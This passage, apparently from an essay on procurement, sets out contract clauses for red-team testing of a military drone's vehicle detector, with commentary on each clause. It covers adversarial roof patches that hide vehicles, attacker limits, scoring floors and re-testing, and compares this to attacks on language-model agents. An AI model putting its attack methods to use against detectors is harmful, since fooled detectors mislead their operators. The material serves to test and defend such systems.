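> 2. Attacker. The attackers shall have all the files in part 1. They may attach up to two printed sheets to a vehicle, which together may cover no more than 15% of its area as seen from above. They may not alter an image after the camera has taken it. The test covers heights from 40 to 120 metres and viewing angles from 45° above the horizon to vertical.

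The attackers get the files because an enemy may recover them from a crashed drone. They must use printed sheets because an enemy on the ground can't edit the drone's pictures. The area limit allows the roof patches that Du and colleagues filmed, which covered about 12% of a car. The heights matter because RAND's patches stopped working above 30 metres, while other patches still worked at 60. For an agent, this part would instead limit which documents the attacker can write and how many live attempts it gets.

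> 3. Budget and effort. The Buyer shall choose three teams, none of which helped build or train the detector. After delivery, each shall work separately for at least eight weeks and design an attack for this detector. At least one team shall use gradients and at least one shall not. Each shall continue until doubling its search hides fewer than one additional vehicle in 100, and until its method finds 95% of the weaknesses that the Buyer has planted in a test copy of the detector. The most damaging result counts.

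The clause needs both a stopping rule and a second method because defences such as ensemble diversity held out partly against one attack and not at all against another. The number of teams follows from Kaur's calculation. A buyer who starts at even odds that a detector is weak, and who thinks fielding a weak one is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs evidence that divides those odds by at least 100. In this clause, a team fails if it leaves the detector above the floor in part 4. Two failed teams with rates of 0.9 and 0.1 divide the odds by 81 and three divide them by 729, so the buyer needs three. The planted weaknesses give a rough check that a team is skilled enough for its failure to count as evidence.

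> 4. Floors. For each class of vehicle, the detector shall find at least 90% of vehicles with no attack and at least 70% under attack, with no more than one false alarm per ten images in either case. A vehicle counts as found only if the detector reports it at the confidence setting that operators will use. Exceeding one floor shall not make up for missing another.

Each vehicle class needs its own accuracy floor because an enemy will disguise its missile launchers first. The clause counts missed vehicles rather than drops in confidence because a patch can lower a detector's confidence without making it miss the vehicle. Without the limit on false alarms, a supplier could meet both accuracy floors by making the detector report a vehicle almost everywhere. The last sentence of the clause prohibits trading one threshold against another, which the Pentagon's guidebook allows.

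> 5. Sample. The teams shall design their patterns on practice images. The Buyer shall use software to draw the patterns into images of at least 1,000 vehicles of each class that do not appear in the practice images, and score the results. The Buyer shall then print the most damaging pattern and fly at least 60 passes, each over a different vehicle and each counting as one trial. The floors apply to the 95% lower confidence bound, and in the outdoor test they apply to all classes combined.

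Scoring on fresh images follows CAISI's practice with agents, and the patterns drawn into the images follow MITRE's green boards. To demonstrate a 70% detection rate under attack, the detector must find about 725 of 1,000 vehicles in the images and 49 of 60 (82%) outdoors, where the sample is smaller. A supplier can reduce the outdoor margin by paying for more passes. Each pass counts as one trial, however many video frames it contains, because errors in neighbouring frames tend to occur together.

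> 6. Secrecy. When the parties sign, the Buyer shall give the Supplier the rules, the scoring program and a set of practice images. The Buyer shall keep the scoring images and the teams' patterns secret until it has a result, and shall then give the Supplier every image it counted as a miss.

The Buyer keeps the test images secret until after the test because some language-model defences have passed only fixed tests. It publishes everything else so that the Supplier can price the test, as armour makers can. The Supplier sees the images afterwards because the scoring can be wrong, as it was in the first re-evaluation of "ensemble everything everywhere".

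> 7. Expiry and re-testing. The result expires after two years, or earlier if either party changes the camera or any file in part 1, if the detector goes into service in terrain the test left out, or if the Buyer learns of an attack that hides vehicles from a similar detector. A named officer of the Buyer shall decide whether any of these has happened. Every re-test shall include a new search for patterns.

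Richard and colleagues propose assigning an owner and expiry conditions to uncertainty that testing can't remove, and Owotogbe and colleagues note that robustness evidence becomes outdated as data, models and conditions change. A two-year expiry period is cautious for a detector with adversarial training, since AutoAttack's figure for Mądry's network has held since 2020. It would be too long for an agent, because fixed attacks on agents have become outdated in a year or two. The triggers don't include losing a drone because the test already assumed that the enemy had the files. A contract that tested only transfer attacks would have to add that trigger.

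> 8. Cost of a new attack. If, within five years of acceptance, an attack within the limits of part 2 brings the detector's performance below a floor in part 4, the Supplier shall repair the detector at its own cost, up to 15% of the contract price, and the Buyer shall pay for the re-test. If the attack exceeds those limits, the Buyer shall pay for the repair and the re-test. If the Supplier's records show that it knew of the attack before acceptance, the Supplier shall pay for the repair and the re-test, without a cap.

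The Pentagon's manuals don't assign this cost to anyone, and CNAS's recommendations don't mention it. Without a contract term that assigns it, the air force would have to rely on the untested argument that the weakness was a latent defect. The cap lets a supplier price the risk. If it expects a one-in-five chance of a repair that costs the full 15%, it has to add about 3% to its bid, and the buyer can compare that with the cost of carrying the risk itself.

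The limits in part 2 decide most disputes about who pays, so before signing, the supplier will want a smaller sheet and the buyer a larger one. Under these limits, the supplier pays for a failure caused by a new pattern on the roof, and the buyer pays if the cause is a net over the whole vehicle. Since both parties hold the fingerprinted files and the scoring program, either can rerun the attack and check whether it stayed within the 15%.
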